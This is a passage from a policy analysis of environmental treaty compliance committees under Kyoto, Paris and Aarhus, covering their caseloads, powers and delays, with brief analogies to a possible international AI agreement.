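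A facilitative committee could probably have achieved the same result. Liechtenstein had the units and wanted to retire them, but it needed someone with the authority to reopen the system.

### The facilitative branch

The facilitative branch had very little to do, with only one listed case. In May 2006, South Africa complained on behalf of the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, that some industrialized Parties had not submitted progress reports. Members disagreed about whether one country could bring a case for a whole group. They could not reach the three-quarters majority needed to take up the complaint, and for most of the countries they could not reach one to reject it either, so the complaint lapsed without an answer.

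In October 2008 the committee noted "with increasing concern" that Luxembourg still had not submitted its latest general report on climate policy, which was nearly three years overdue.

The branch also took years to act on its duty to give early warnings. Members agreed on working arrangements only in February 2012, in the last year of the first commitment period. They then considered Austria, Croatia and Italy, and decided each time that they did not have enough information to proceed. The information came from expert reviews, which described a country's situation some time later.

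Canada was the exception. Its target was to bring emissions 6 per cent below their base-year level, but it projected that they would be 21 per cent above it. It had also told reviewers that it did not plan to buy many units. The review reporting this came out in November 2011, and in December Canada gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The branch wrote to Canada on 9 February 2012, offering a dialogue and advice. In April Canada's climate ambassador replied that there was "little value in further engagement", because Canada would no longer be a Party when the time came to assess its compliance. The branch published the letters and closed the matter in October.

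### What Canada's exit shows about penalties

Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the commitment period ended. People can easily take the withdrawal as proof that penalties drive countries away, and fear of that effect helped keep penalties out of the Paris Agreement.

There may be a different explanation. A gap of 27 percentage points in each of five years adds up to 1.35 times Canada's annual base-year emissions, and the penalty rate would have raised this to about 1.76 times. But Canada had already said it would not accept a target for the second period, so there would have been no allowance to deduct this from. A ban on selling units would hardly have hurt a country so short of them. That left only a public finding of breach and a duty to write a plan.

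When Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the country's withdrawal, he put the cost of meeting its Kyoto target at around C$14 billion. The government also objected that the United States and China, the largest emitters, had no Kyoto targets. Canada probably left mainly to escape the obligation and the embarrassment of breaking it, and a purely facilitative committee would not have removed either motive.

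Canada's earlier case supports this reading. In 2008 reviewers found that its registry was not ready. Canada took part in the proceedings and got the registry working, and the branch dropped the case. The same procedure, including the threat of suspension, did not lead Canada to withdraw when the fault cost little to fix.

The exit reveals a flaw in the treaty's timing. A Party could leave on one year's notice, but nobody could judge whether it had met its target until the commitment period was over, so a government that foresaw a breach had several years to leave. Shorter periods would have narrowed this gap, as would a rule that let the enforcement branch judge a former Party for the years in which it was a member.

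### The committee runs out of work

Both branches finished their core work in September 2025. The enforcement branch had closed Liechtenstein's case, and the facilitative branch had gone through the last of the annual reviews. UN Climate Change's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025) reports that the committee saw no need to schedule further meetings and asked the governing body to consider its future.

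That November the governing body thanked the committee for twenty years of work and postponed the question by a year, according to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2026). The Parties were therefore due to discuss it in Antalya in November 2026, but it is unclear what, if anything, they decided. The committee still formally exists and its bureau can call a meeting if necessary, but it has no current targets to enforce.

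## How does the Paris Agreement committee deal with missed obligations?

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee writes to governments that have missed a deadline, asks them why, and offers to put them in touch with people who can help. It cannot suspend a right or impose a penalty. Yet it has had far more cases than the Kyoto Protocol's committee ever did. At a single meeting in April 2025 it opened cases on 171 of the treaty's 195 Parties because they had not submitted a new climate plan. By July 2026 the number without a new plan had fallen to 45, but most of the late plans would probably have arrived without the committee. Twelve governments with overdue documents had never answered its letters.

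### Article 15 and the ways into a case

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement creates the committee and requires it to work in a "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive" way and to pay attention to what each country is able to do. The governing body wrote the detailed rules in 2018.

Nearly all the committee's cases concern two duties. Every five years, each Party must submit a *nationally determined contribution* (NDC), a climate plan with an emission target that the government chooses. Every two years, most Parties must also submit a *transparency report*, with an inventory of their emissions and an account of their progress towards the NDC. The least developed countries and small island states may submit these reports when they choose.

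An issue can reach the committee in four ways, according to C2ES, an American climate policy institute:

- Self-referral: this may concern any part of the treaty.
- A missing document or absence: the committee opens a case automatically if a Party has no NDC, has not sent a mandatory transparency report, or has not taken part in a question-and-answer session with other Parties about its progress. Developed countries must also send a forecast of their climate finance every two years.
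- Faulty reports: the committee may take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a Party's reports and the reporting rules, but only if that Party consents.
- Systemic issues: the committee may tell the governing body about a problem that many Parties share, and recommend a response.

In practice, the committee has dealt almost entirely with parties' failure to submit documents. The reports on its meetings from April 2025 to July 2026 mention no party referring itself to the committee.

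The committee has not yet taken up a faulty report either. UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026) records that by July 2026 the committee had looked at 43 expert reviews of transparency reports, but its members had not agreed on what makes an inconsistency significant or persistent. They had held a training session, consulted the lead reviewers and seen a database of the faults reviewers had found. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because a fault can hardly be persistent after one report, and the second reports are not due until 31 December 2026. Even then, a government can refuse to discuss the matter. Under the Kyoto Protocol, reviewers could send a problem to that treaty's compliance committee without the government's permission.

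The question-and-answer sessions have produced no cases so far, mainly because most Parties have not yet had one. By July 2026, 49 of 194 Parties had taken part, and the secretariat had scheduled 37 more for November. A government cannot avoid a session by failing to report, because the secretariat must arrange one if a transparency report is more than a year late.

The finance forecasts show how an automatic check can stall. Committee members disagree about which countries count as developed. Some would go by how a country describes itself in its transparency report, and others by a list attached to the 1992 climate convention. The committee has reported no new case about a missing forecast since the last deadline, at the end of 2024.

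### Why a weak plan does not open a case

Under the 2018 rules, the committee may check only whether a country has submitted its plan or report in automatic cases, not what the document says. Suppose Sandria submits a two-page NDC on time and plans to let its emissions double, while its neighbour submits an ambitious NDC six months late. The committee contacts only the neighbour. Even if Sandria then emits more than it planned, the committee still can't open an automatic case as long as Sandria sends its reports.

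The limit follows partly from the treaty's wording. Article 4 obliges each Party to prepare, communicate and maintain an NDC that it intends to achieve, and to pursue domestic measures with that aim. It does not oblige the Party to reach the target, so missing the target is not in itself a breach. Negotiators chose this wording because Kyoto's binding targets had kept the United States out and had not stopped Canada from withdrawing, and because the American government wanted an agreement it could join without a Senate vote.

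The committee would also have little to measure a plan against. The Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialized country a numerical emissions target, whereas the Paris Agreement lets each government choose its own target and the target's form. At the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, governments failed to agree even on further guidance about the features of NDCs (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). The item passed automatically to the next session.

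The ICJ's 2025 opinion makes the exclusion more awkward than it was in 2018. The Court said governments do not have unlimited discretion over their NDCs, which must reflect their highest possible ambition. A plan could therefore breach the treaty, in the Court's view, without giving the committee anything to examine. Sandria could still refer itself for lack of ambition, but it seems to have little reason to.

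The committee has to do some interpretation to decide what counts as a new NDC. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) describes a disagreement over the treaty's phrase "successive" NDCs. Some members thought that a new plan must run to a later year than the old one. Others would accept a plan that went further in some other way, or tied "successive" to the five-year cycle. The committee did agree that, at a minimum, a government must have submitted the plan after 13 December 2023, when the Parties adopted the outcome of the first *global stocktake*, a review of their collective progress.

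The committee has been more cautious about documents of uncertain status. Some governments sent the secretariat papers related to their NDCs but did not call them NDCs. The committee advised the secretariat to ask each government what it had meant to submit.

A committee with the same limit in an AI agreement could check that a government had published its plan for testing advanced models, but it would have to accept the plan even if it included no serious tests.

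### The measures available

The 2018 rules give the committee five measures. It can:

- hold a dialogue with the Party about its difficulties and possible sources of support;
- help the Party approach the treaty's finance, technology and training bodies;
- make recommendations to the Party and, if the Party agrees, pass them on to those bodies;
- recommend an action plan, and help to write it if the Party asks;
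- issue findings of fact, but only about missing documents and absences.

A finding of fact about a named Party is the measure on this list that comes closest to pressure. In July 2026, seventeen months after the NDC deadline, the committee was still considering how to use the list, and several members volunteered to work on the question before the next meeting. The committee had so far relied mostly on letters and conversations.

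The committee also lacks the financial leverage that the Montreal committee had over Russia. It can introduce a government to a funder, but the funder does not have to wait for the committee's opinion. The committee is short of money and has held its consultations online because it could not pay for in-person meetings.

### The cases opened in April 2025

Governments had agreed to submit their NDCs at least nine months before the climate conference of November 2025, which made the deadline 10 February. *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges* (Dunne, 2025) reports that only 13 Parties had published plans for 2035 by then. The Parties that missed it produced 83 per cent of the world's emissions. The committee's own figures imply that 18 Parties were on time, probably because it also counted recent plans that ended before 2035.

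By the time the committee met in Bonn from 1 to 4 April 2025, another six Parties had submitted their plans. The committee took no action on those six and opened cases on the remaining 171.

The committee treated the first transparency reports, due on 31 December 2024, in the same way. It took no further action on 11 Parties that had sent theirs late but before the meeting ended. It opened cases on 37 others. Of these, 30 had sent no emissions inventory, 33 had not reported on progress towards their NDCs, and two developed countries had not reported on the support they gave to others. Some had missed more than one of these duties.

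C2ES counts 208 Parties with cases, apparently by adding 171 and 37. The treaty had only 195 Parties, so at least 13 must have had both kinds of case.

| End of committee meeting | Parties without a new NDC | Parties missing a mandatory transparency report or part of one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | 171 | 37 |
| 18 July 2025 | 163 | 33 |
| 2 October 2025 | 130 | 28 |
| 27 March 2026 | 55 | 15 |
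| 10 July 2026 | 45 | 14 |

The United States left the treaty in January 2026, which reduced the number of Parties to 194. Transparency reports were mandatory for 119 of them.

After the April meeting the committee notified the Parties concerned and proposed that they send an explanation by 22 September. By July, 23 had replied about their NDCs. Some governments wanted more time. The committee could be flexible about the reply date, but it told governments that it had no power to change the deadlines for the plans and reports themselves.

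Four Parties asked to speak to the committee, which held its first consultations with them online during its meeting of 29 September to 2 October 2025. Representatives of funding, technology and training bodies joined when a Party wanted them. The governments explained what was delaying them and when they expected to finish. Some had already received help, while others said it was not enough. The committee offered to help them deal with the funding bodies and get prompt answers. Nine months later it was still following up with three of the four. It also held an initial online exchange with another Party in July 2026.

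### The reasons governments gave

Many replies described problems that a facilitative committee exists to solve. Money had arrived late or not at all, and some institutions that were supposed to help had not responded. Some governments lacked a working emissions inventory, data for whole sectors, or staff who could build models. Others blamed slow procurement, changes of government, or the time needed for public consultation and official approval. The replies also mentioned political instability, armed conflict, illegal occupation and genocide, which are far beyond any committee's power to resolve.

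The committee listed these reasons without saying how many Parties gave each one or whether it had checked them, so the list can't settle the old dispute over why states fail to comply. Lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation when Parties with most of the world's emissions miss the same deadline. The European Union, for example, had plenty of money and experts, but its member states spent much of 2025 arguing over their 2040 climate target, which delayed their plan for 2035.

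So many Parties were late at once that the deadline itself may have been part of the problem. Some committee members wanted the governing body to set an explicit date for the next round and publicize it better. The committee could give this kind of advice by raising the matter as a systemic issue. It had noticed that possibility in April 2025, but in July 2026 its members were still discussing how to develop criteria for what counts as a systemic issue.

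### Did the committee bring in the late plans?

The number of Parties without a new NDC fell by 126 in fifteen months, and the committee was in contact with governments throughout. The timing is only modest evidence that the committee caused the fall. Eight plans arrived in the three and a half months after it opened the cases. Another 33 came between mid-July and early October 2025, but UN officials had asked for plans by September so that they could include them in a report on the world's combined targets. That report covered plans received by 30 September, according to World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2025). The committee's deadline for replies fell in the same month, so its effect is impossible to separate from that of the UN request.

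The largest fall, of 75 Parties, came between October 2025 and March 2026. The annual climate conference took place in Brazil during that period, and governments like to have something to announce at these conferences. The European Union and its 27 member states, which count as 28 Parties, account for 28 of the 75. They submitted a joint plan in November 2025, after settling their internal dispute.

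In the previous round, Parties were supposed to submit new or updated NDCs in 2020, before the committee had finished its rules of procedure. By early November 2021, 151 of 192 Parties had done so, about the same share as the 149 of 194 that had submitted in the current round by July 2026. The comparison is rough, because the pandemic disrupted the earlier round and the two requests were not identical, but most governments evidently eventually submit their plans without a compliance case.

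Transparency reports may be a better test because politicians rarely announce them at summits. Eleven Parties sent late reports in the three months before the committee acted, but only four resolved their cases in the three and a half months afterwards. Parties with the easiest cases probably reported first, which would explain some of the slowdown. The number of open cases then fell by 13 between October 2025 and March 2026, after the committee decided to pursue governments that had not replied. This drop is the best sign in the figures that the committee's persistence helped, although some of those governments might have finished their work anyway.

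The committee was more clearly useful in corresponding with governments. It obtained submission dates from those that had given none and wrote again to those whose dates had passed. In October 2025 it counted more than 45 Parties that had sent it no information about their cases. By July 2026 there were 12, though some of the others may have left the list by submitting the missing document without replying to the committee.

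More plans arrived before the Antalya conference. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments never adopted, counted 167 Parties with new NDCs by 18 November 2026. That would leave 27 without one. The committee had kept pressing for plans since July, but the approaching conference may also have prompted Parties to submit them, so the cause is again uncertain.

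### Should the committee name the Parties that did not answer?

Each of the twelve silent Parties had failed to submit an NDC, a transparency report or both, and had ignored several reminders. The committee cannot start helping a government that won't say what it needs. In March 2026, the committee had put off deciding whether to name the twelve, and in July its members disagreed again. They decided to invite the twelve to a consultation in September and then, depending on their responses, discuss whether to name them in the annual report.

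The committee did not publish its members' arguments for and against naming governments, but Article 15 could support both sides. Members who favour naming can point out that the committee has to be transparent. Publicity is also the only pressure left when a government ignores all of the committee's letters. Opponents can cite the rule that the committee must not punish.

Naming the countries would reveal less than it seems to, because the treaty's register of NDCs is public and anyone can work out which countries have no new plan. changemakr.asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reported, for instance, that Oman had published its plan after the July meeting. The register does not show which governments have refused to reply to the committee. This matters because a country at war that keeps in touch with the committee is in a different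 position from one that has stopped answering.

The September meeting was due to run from the 1st to the 4th in Bonn. UNFCCC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) listed the consultation with the twelve and the draft annual report as agenda items. It is unclear whether the committee named any of the twelve. UNFCCC's *CMA 8* (2026) also listed the committee's work on the governing body's agenda in Antalya, but it is unclear what the Parties decided about it.

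In July, 14 Parties still owed all or part of their first transparency reports, and the second reports are due on 31 December 2026. The committee plans to meet again in early 2027, after that deadline. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) repeats that the committee's approach will remain non-punitive.

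## What happens when the public can complain, as under the Aarhus Convention?

Under the Aarhus Convention, any person or organisation can complain to the compliance committee that a government has broken the treaty. Governments have hardly ever complained about each other, so without complaints from the public the committee would have had little to do. Its findings have led several countries and the EU to change their laws, but complainants now wait about seven years for a finding. The EU and the United Kingdom have each delayed the governing body's endorsement of findings against them.

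### The three rights

The convention takes its name from the Danish city where governments signed it in 1998. It has 48 Parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, including the EU and all its member states. It gives the public three rights:

- Environmental information: anyone can ask a public authority for information about the environment without explaining why. The authority can refuse only on listed grounds, which include national defence and commercial confidentiality.
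- Participation: the public can comment before the authorities permit a project such as a nuclear plant, or adopt plans and certain rules that affect the environment.
- Access to justice: people can ask a court or another review body to examine a refusal of information, a permit or a breach of national environmental law. The procedure must be fair, timely and not prohibitively expensive.

EEB's *Challenge accepted* (2025), a report from a network of European environmental groups, describes access to justice as the legal safeguard for the other two rights, access to information and public participation. A ministry has little reason to answer an awkward request for information if no court can order it to.

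The governing body created the committee at its first meeting, in Lucca, Italy, in October 2002. The committee's rules, Decision I/7, are in the *Report of the 1st Meeting of the Parties* (2004) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which provides the secretariat. The nine members serve as individuals and without pay. UNECE's *Aarhus implementation guide* traces the design to human rights treaties, several of which let people complain about their own governments.

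### How a complaint proceeds

Suppose Sandria has joined the convention. A residents' group asks the environment ministry for emissions data on a planned waste incinerator, and the ministry refuses. The group sends the committee a letter, called a *communication from the public*, and encloses the refusal. The group doesn't need a lawyer or proof that the incinerator will harm its members.

The committee first decides whether the complaint is admissible. Under Decision I/7, it must reject complaints that are anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or outside the scope of the treaty. It must also consider *domestic remedies*, meaning Sandria's own courts and appeal bodies. If the group could have appealed to an information tribunal but didn't, the committee may decline the case. But the rule is looser than in most human rights treaties, because the committee can go ahead when a remedy would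 take unreasonably long or would obviously not help.

The committee then sends the complaint to Sandria's government, which has up to five months to reply. Both sides can speak at a hearing. The committee deliberates in private, sends its draft findings to both sides for comment, and then adopts a final version. If it finds a breach, it usually recommends a change, such as a law requiring ministries to release emissions data. It cannot cancel the incinerator's permit or award the group any money.

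Sandria may accept the recommendations at once. Otherwise they go to the governing body, which meets only every four years. The governing body can revise the draft decision before adopting it, and has long adopted such decisions by consensus. Once the governing body has endorsed the findings, Sandria must submit a plan and progress reports, and the committee tells the next meeting whether Sandria has done enough.

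### The caseload and the queue

The figures below combine information from UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the eighty-eighth meeting* (2025), Bechtel's *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties* (2025), Schneider and Andrusevych's *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004-2025* (2026), and Landmark Chambers' *A cornucopia of Aarhus news*. The last is a blog by London barristers, some of whom have represented the UK before the committee.

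| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Complaints from the public, by the committee's numbering | 216 by October 2025 (169 by June 2019) |
| Findings adopted | More than 90 by March 2025 |
| Complaints found inadmissible or closed without findings | 35 per cent by mid-2026 |
| Complaints still open in October 2025 | 39, the oldest from 2014 |
| Decisions on individual Parties' breaches still under follow-up | 18 |
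| Submissions by Parties in the case-law collection | 2, about Ukraine (2004) and Belarus (2015) |

Some of the 90 or more findings cleared the government, so the 18 decisions under follow-up give a better idea of how common breaches are. Each concerns a different Party, so the governing body had found more than a third of the members in breach and was waiting for them to comply. The public made 216 complaints, while Schneider and Andrusevych list two submissions by Parties. They leave out findings that added no new interpretation, so there may have been more than two, but the contrast is still clear.

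In November 2025 the committee was due to confirm the final text of ten findings. The complaints behind them dated from 2016 to 2021 and, counting by calendar year, had taken between four and nine years, with an average of 6.9.

New complaints don't seem to explain the significant increase in workload that the governing body has reported, since they fell from about 11 a year up to mid-2019 to between seven and eight a year after that. The committee has produced four or five findings a year over its lifetime, which is roughly enough to keep up with recent complaints, given that a third drop out. The backlog probably built up earlier, and the committee has never had the capacity to clear it. Following up old decisions also takes time that it could spend on new findings. It has two full-time staff, according to Bechtel.

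### The EU's thirteen-year case

In 2008 ClientEarth, a legal charity, complained that environmental groups had almost no way to challenge decisions by EU institutions. To bring such a case directly before the EU courts, an applicant must usually show that the decision concerns them individually. The courts have read this to mean that the applicant must belong to a closed group whose members could be identified when the institution acted. Pollution tends to affect many people, so hardly anyone qualifies.

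A second route was the Aarhus Regulation, an EU law of 2006 that let environmental groups ask an institution to review its own decision. But it covered only decisions about individual cases, taken under environmental law. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, an article on the dispute, reports that around 80 per cent of the requests lodged with the European Commission between 2007 and 2020 were wholly or partly inadmissible, more than half of those because the decision was too general. For instance, the EU courts held that nobody could request a review of the Commission's decision to extend the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate, because the extension was a general measure.

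In 2011 the committee concluded that the courts' approach, if it continued, would breach the convention unless the review procedure made up for it. The committee postponed examining that procedure because a relevant case was pending before the EU courts. On 17 March 2017, nine years after the complaint, it found that the procedure did not make up for the lack of access to court and that the EU was in breach.

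Until then the EU had supported every finding the committee had made, according to Transport & Environment's *EU violating standard on environmental justice*. This time the Commission rejected the findings, arguing that a treaty could not alter the division of powers within the EU and that politicians could not instruct judges. Government ministers pushed for a compromise in which the governing body would merely "take note" of the findings and drop its references to the EU courts. The University of Eastern Finland's *Environmental democracy under pressure* says that several member states reportedly disliked the Commission's position but had to support a common line.

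The other Parties refused the compromise when the governing body met in Montenegro in September 2017, but they could not realistically outvote the EU. Without consensus, a decision needs three-quarters of the votes cast, and the EU has 27 of the 48 votes. The Parties postponed the matter to 2021.

The EU used the four years to change its law. Member states asked the Commission for a study in 2018, and the Commission proposed amendments in October 2020. The committee advised on the draft and criticised an exception for decisions that national authorities would still have to carry out, and the final text dropped the exception. Since 2021, environmental groups have been able to request a review of any non-legislative EU measure that may break environmental law, whatever its main purpose, including general measures such as the glyphosate extension. Other members of the public can do so under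 certain conditions. The governing body endorsed the findings in October 2021.

The rule on direct access to the EU courts has not changed. But the EU evidently took the committee's findings seriously, since it rewrote its legislation around them and accepted the committee's advice on the wording. Environmental groups and some governments had also pressed for reform, so the committee was not solely responsible for it.

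The EU also had a decision postponed in a case about state aid, the subsidies that governments give to companies with the Commission's approval. The committee had found in March 2021 that the public must be able to challenge approvals that break environmental law. The EU introduced a review procedure in May 2025, and the committee then concluded that it had complied. Both delays ended in reform, which is better than an endorsed finding that a government ignores. But *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* warns that they set a dangerous precedent, and events at the next meeting of the governing body supported that warning.

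### The Brexit bill

In 2017 the British government introduced the EU Withdrawal Bill, which would decide what happened to EU law in the UK, including most of its environmental law. Friends of the Earth complained that ministers had not consulted the public on the draft before sending it to Parliament. Article 8 of the convention requires Parties to strive to promote public participation when public authorities prepare legally binding rules that may significantly affect the environment.

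The committee's draft findings became public in July 2025. As LexisNexis (2025) summarised them, the UK had not allowed time for consultation, published the draft bill or given people a chance to comment. The committee adopted its final findings on 3 October. Friends of the Earth's *UN committee finds UK breached Aarhus rights* (2025) called the result a big win for democracy and stressed the broader finding that the UK still had no consistent framework for public input on draft laws of this kind.

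That broader point worried governments. The convention does not cover bodies acting in a legislative capacity, as the committee had said in the first part of the EU case. The new findings concerned the earlier stage, when ministers are still drafting legislation. If the reading holds, a minister in any of the 48 Parties who drafts a bill with serious environmental effects has to seek the public's views before parliament sees it. A government could reasonably want time to consider that duty.

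### The meeting of November 2025

The governing body met in Geneva on 17 November, 45 days after the committee had adopted the UK findings. The Council of the EU's *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States* shows that EU governments had considered removing or postponing any finding that the Parties had received less than nine or twelve months before the meeting. This would have affected decisions on eight countries, six of them EU members.

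Accounts differ on what happened next. Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025) says that the EU proposed an extra meeting in 2026 for the recent findings, because their volume and complexity had prevented a proper assessment. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg, two legal academics, say that the UK, with EU support, tried to postpone all discussion of the findings to 2029. They say the EU backed down after the committee objected, but the UK did not and warned of "constitutional upheaval".

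The committee's chair, Áine Ryall, told the governments, "We have played by your rules." The committee had met every deadline, and the Parties had considered findings on the same timetable at their previous six meetings. Eleanor Sharpston, a committee member and former advocate general at the EU's highest court, said that rule changes should not apply retroactively.

Both sides had a point. Six weeks is short for a government that has to work out what another country's case means for its own lawmaking, but the Parties had chosen that timetable themselves. The UK had less excuse than other governments, since it had known about the complaint for eight years and had seen the draft findings in the summer.

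In the end the Parties postponed only the decision on the UK. The UK also reserved its position on any new interpretation in the decisions about other countries. Barritt and Day, in *Standoff in Geneva threatens Access to Environmental Justice*, thought the UK government did not want outsiders to hold it to account. They also pointed out that the postponed decision covered more than Brexit, including a long-running dispute about the cost of going to court in environmental cases. No5 (2026), another barristers' chambers, traces that dispute to complaints made in 2013. The argument about a late finding therefore also delayed the follow-up to a much older finding.

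In April 2026 the committee asked the UK for a plan of action. The government declined, arguing that the governing body had not endorsed the decision and that a plan would therefore not support "the long-term integrity of the Convention's compliance mechanism". This argument is fair for the Brexit findings but weaker for legal costs, because the governing body had already recorded that breach in 2017 and 2021.

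The Parties' next ordinary meeting is in 2029, but they have already begun to review how the compliance procedure works. In June 2026, the EU backed a British suggestion that the review might lead to changes in Decision I/7, according to the Council of the EU's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026).

### What authority does a finding have?

Governments fight over endorsement because it changes a finding's legal weight. Decision I/7 describes the procedure as non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative, and a finding alone does not bind anyone. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025) states that an endorsed finding becomes an official interpretation of the convention and binds all the Parties. Ebbesson, a former chair of the committee, writes more cautiously in *Ten years a chair* (2025) that endorsement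 has a "significant legal effect" on how the convention is interpreted.

The Commission treats the committee's endorsed findings as binding in its dealings with other governments, but the EU courts, which could enforce them inside the EU, have avoided ruling on their status. In one case the General Court, the lower of the two courts, said it did not need to decide the issue because the committee's 2017 findings were still a draft when the Commission took the contested decision. The higher court did not mention the findings on appeal.

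The more cautious view seems safer because, under the ICJ's 2025 opinion, the weight of such decisions depends on real agreement among the Parties. Consensus is good evidence of agreement, but a reservation like the UK's makes it harder to claim that everyone agreed, at least on the new interpretations.

Consensus also gives a single reluctant government a lot of power. The UK did not have the votes to block a decision on its own, but the other Parties preferred to wait rather than call a vote. They had called one in 2021 over Belarus, which then left the convention.

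### Do the findings change national law?

Governments often comply with the committee's findings, though slowly. Bechtel credits the committee with wider rights to challenge public authorities in Germany, more public participation in Czech environmental assessments, and the UK's rules limiting legal costs. Bechtel works for ClientEarth, which brought the EU case, and it is hard to know how many of these reforms would have happened anyway. The EU case is stronger evidence because the sequence from finding to draft law to committee advice is well documented.

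The wider record is less encouraging. Of the committee's rulings on access to justice from 2004 to 2012, 59 per cent led to no recorded progress. A later count might look better, because governments can be slow to comply, and the EU took four years to act on a final finding. But some governments disagree with the committee. Bulgaria has maintained for years that the convention does not require it to let the public challenge certain spatial plans and permits in court. Advice has not resolved the disagreement, nor has the formal caution that the governing body has had in place since 2017.

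Complainants suffer most from delay. Parliament passed the Withdrawal Bill in 2018, and the UK left the EU in 2020, more than five years before the committee ruled. Landmark Chambers notes similar delays in a case about HS2, a British high-speed railway. In March 2025 the committee adopted findings on a 2020 complaint about whether people in Portugal had been able to take part in Spain's decision to keep the Almaraz nuclear plant running. A finding this late can still improve the rules for the next project, but the complainants have usually lost what they were trying to protect. Delay is also awkward for a treaty that requires national courts to be timely, and Ebbesson names the lack of timely reviews as the main concern about the committee's work.

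In 2021 the Parties created a separate post, the Special Rapporteur on environmental defenders, partly because the committee was too slow to help people facing harassment or prosecution for using their rights. They have been less willing to pay for the committee itself. At the 2025 meeting they kept contributions voluntary, although the secretariat had only about $20,000 available for 2026. In 2026 the committee considered saving time with summary decisions on admissibility, and its chair proposed that it do less during the follow-up to old cases. The chair's proposal worries me because follow-up is when governments change their laws.

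### Which features depend on individual rights?

The complaint procedure works well partly because of what the convention protects. Sandria's residents know that the ministry refused their request, and they have the letter to prove it. The committee can decide the case from documents, without inspectors or measurements. The rule on domestic remedies also makes sense, because the residents have a right that a Sandrian court could uphold. The government can fix the problem itself by changing a law or a procedure.

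Few of these advantages would carry over to a treaty that only limits what states produce or emit. The campaigners who found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 had good evidence, but the Montreal Protocol gave them no individual rights and no way to start a case. A treaty could let the public report such breaches without granting individual rights, but its committee would have to check the facts for itself, and most complainants would know much less about what had happened than the residents who complain under Aarhus.

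An AI agreement could use this model if it gave people specific rights. It might entitle the public to see the results of certain safety tests, or protect employees who report dangers, much as Aarhus forbids governments to punish people for using their rights. An engineer who lost a job after making such a report could bring a case with evidence. The model would be less suitable for a limit on computing power in military data centres, because outsiders would seldom know whether a state had exceeded it. Aarhus itself lets governments withhold information to protect national defence.

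## Who can start a case, and which routes do states use?

Governments rarely start cases. By early 2024, one Party had complained about another only twelve times across the environmental compliance committees, and few Parties have reported themselves. Most cases come from secretariats, expert reviewers, the committees themselves and, under the Aarhus Convention, the public.

### Six ways to start a case

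The table includes two more treaties that UNECE serves. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a Party to notify and consult its neighbours before approving a project, such as a canal or power plant, that is likely to cause significant environmental harm across the border. The Water Convention of 1992 covers the rivers, lakes and groundwater that countries share. Treaty documents contain little about political costs, so that column is partly inference.

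| Trigger | Main treaties that allow it | Who has the information | Who bears the political cost | Feared abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referral | Montreal, Kyoto, Paris, Aarhus, Espoo, Water | The Party itself | The Party itself | Asking for money or leniency instead of complying |
| Another Party | Montreal, Kyoto, Aarhus, Espoo, Water | The complaining Party, mostly when harm reaches its territory | Both Parties | Pursuing unrelated quarrels |
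| Secretariat | Montreal, Aarhus | The secretariat, from national reports | The secretariat, which depends on governments for its budget | Officials judging governments |
| The committee itself | Paris, Espoo, Water | The committee, from reports and outside information | The committee as a whole | Intrusion into national decisions |
| Expert reviewers | Kyoto | Reviewers who have checked the data | The review team | Stricter treatment of some countries than others |
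| The public | Aarhus | The people affected | The complainants, who may face harassment at home | Too many weak or politically motivated complaints |

The Espoo and Water Conventions do not let the public start a case directly, but anyone can send information to the relevant committee, which may then open a case itself. Under Espoo, this indirect route is used more often than submissions by Parties. In UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023), case numbers had reached 9 for submissions by Parties, 11 for the committee's own initiatives and 37 for files on information from other sources. These numbers overlap because some files later become initiatives.

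The Espoo committee first asks the governments concerned for their account, and it opens a case only if it has a "profound suspicion" of a breach. Greenpeace, for example, sent it information about the Dutch decision to keep the Borssele nuclear plant running longer. The committee noted that the Netherlands had not notified the national authorities of Belgium and Germany in 2012, but it closed the file because the Dutch had contacted the neighbouring Belgian region and Germany had known about the plans. This screening protects governments from weak accusations, but it also leaves the decision to open a case entirely to the committee.

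The Paris Agreement's negotiators were more worried about abuse. *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees*, a study that draws on interviews with three of them, reports that many governments at first wanted only self-referral. A trigger for non-governmental organisations was "completely unacceptable for many", and some governments immediately rejected letting one Party start a case against another. A 2017 note from the talks warned that additional triggers could make the committee politicized, adversarial, intrusive and redundant. Even self-referral aroused some suspicion, and one negotiator recalled insisting that the committee should not become an "ATM machine" for governments that wanted money.

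### Why Parties seldom complain about each other

Of the twelve complaints, nine were made under Espoo, two under Aarhus and one under Kyoto, according to *State-to-State Procedures before Environmental Compliance Committees* (2024). The two Aarhus complaints concerned a Ukrainian canal and a Belarusian nuclear plant that were also the subject of Espoo cases, so the twelve complaints arose from at most ten disputes. Every complaint except South Africa's under Kyoto was between neighbours.

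Governments probably file so few complaints partly because they see a complaint as a hostile act. The accused state may retaliate by examining the complainant's own record, perhaps under a different treaty, which the study calls a "boomerang effect". A government that suffers no particular harm has little reason to take that risk for the common good.

Such a government would also struggle to find evidence. It can see pollution in its own river, but it seldom knows what a ministry in a distant country has failed to do. Some of the chemicals and waste treaties would not accept its complaint anyway, because they require the complaining Party to have a direct stake in the matter.

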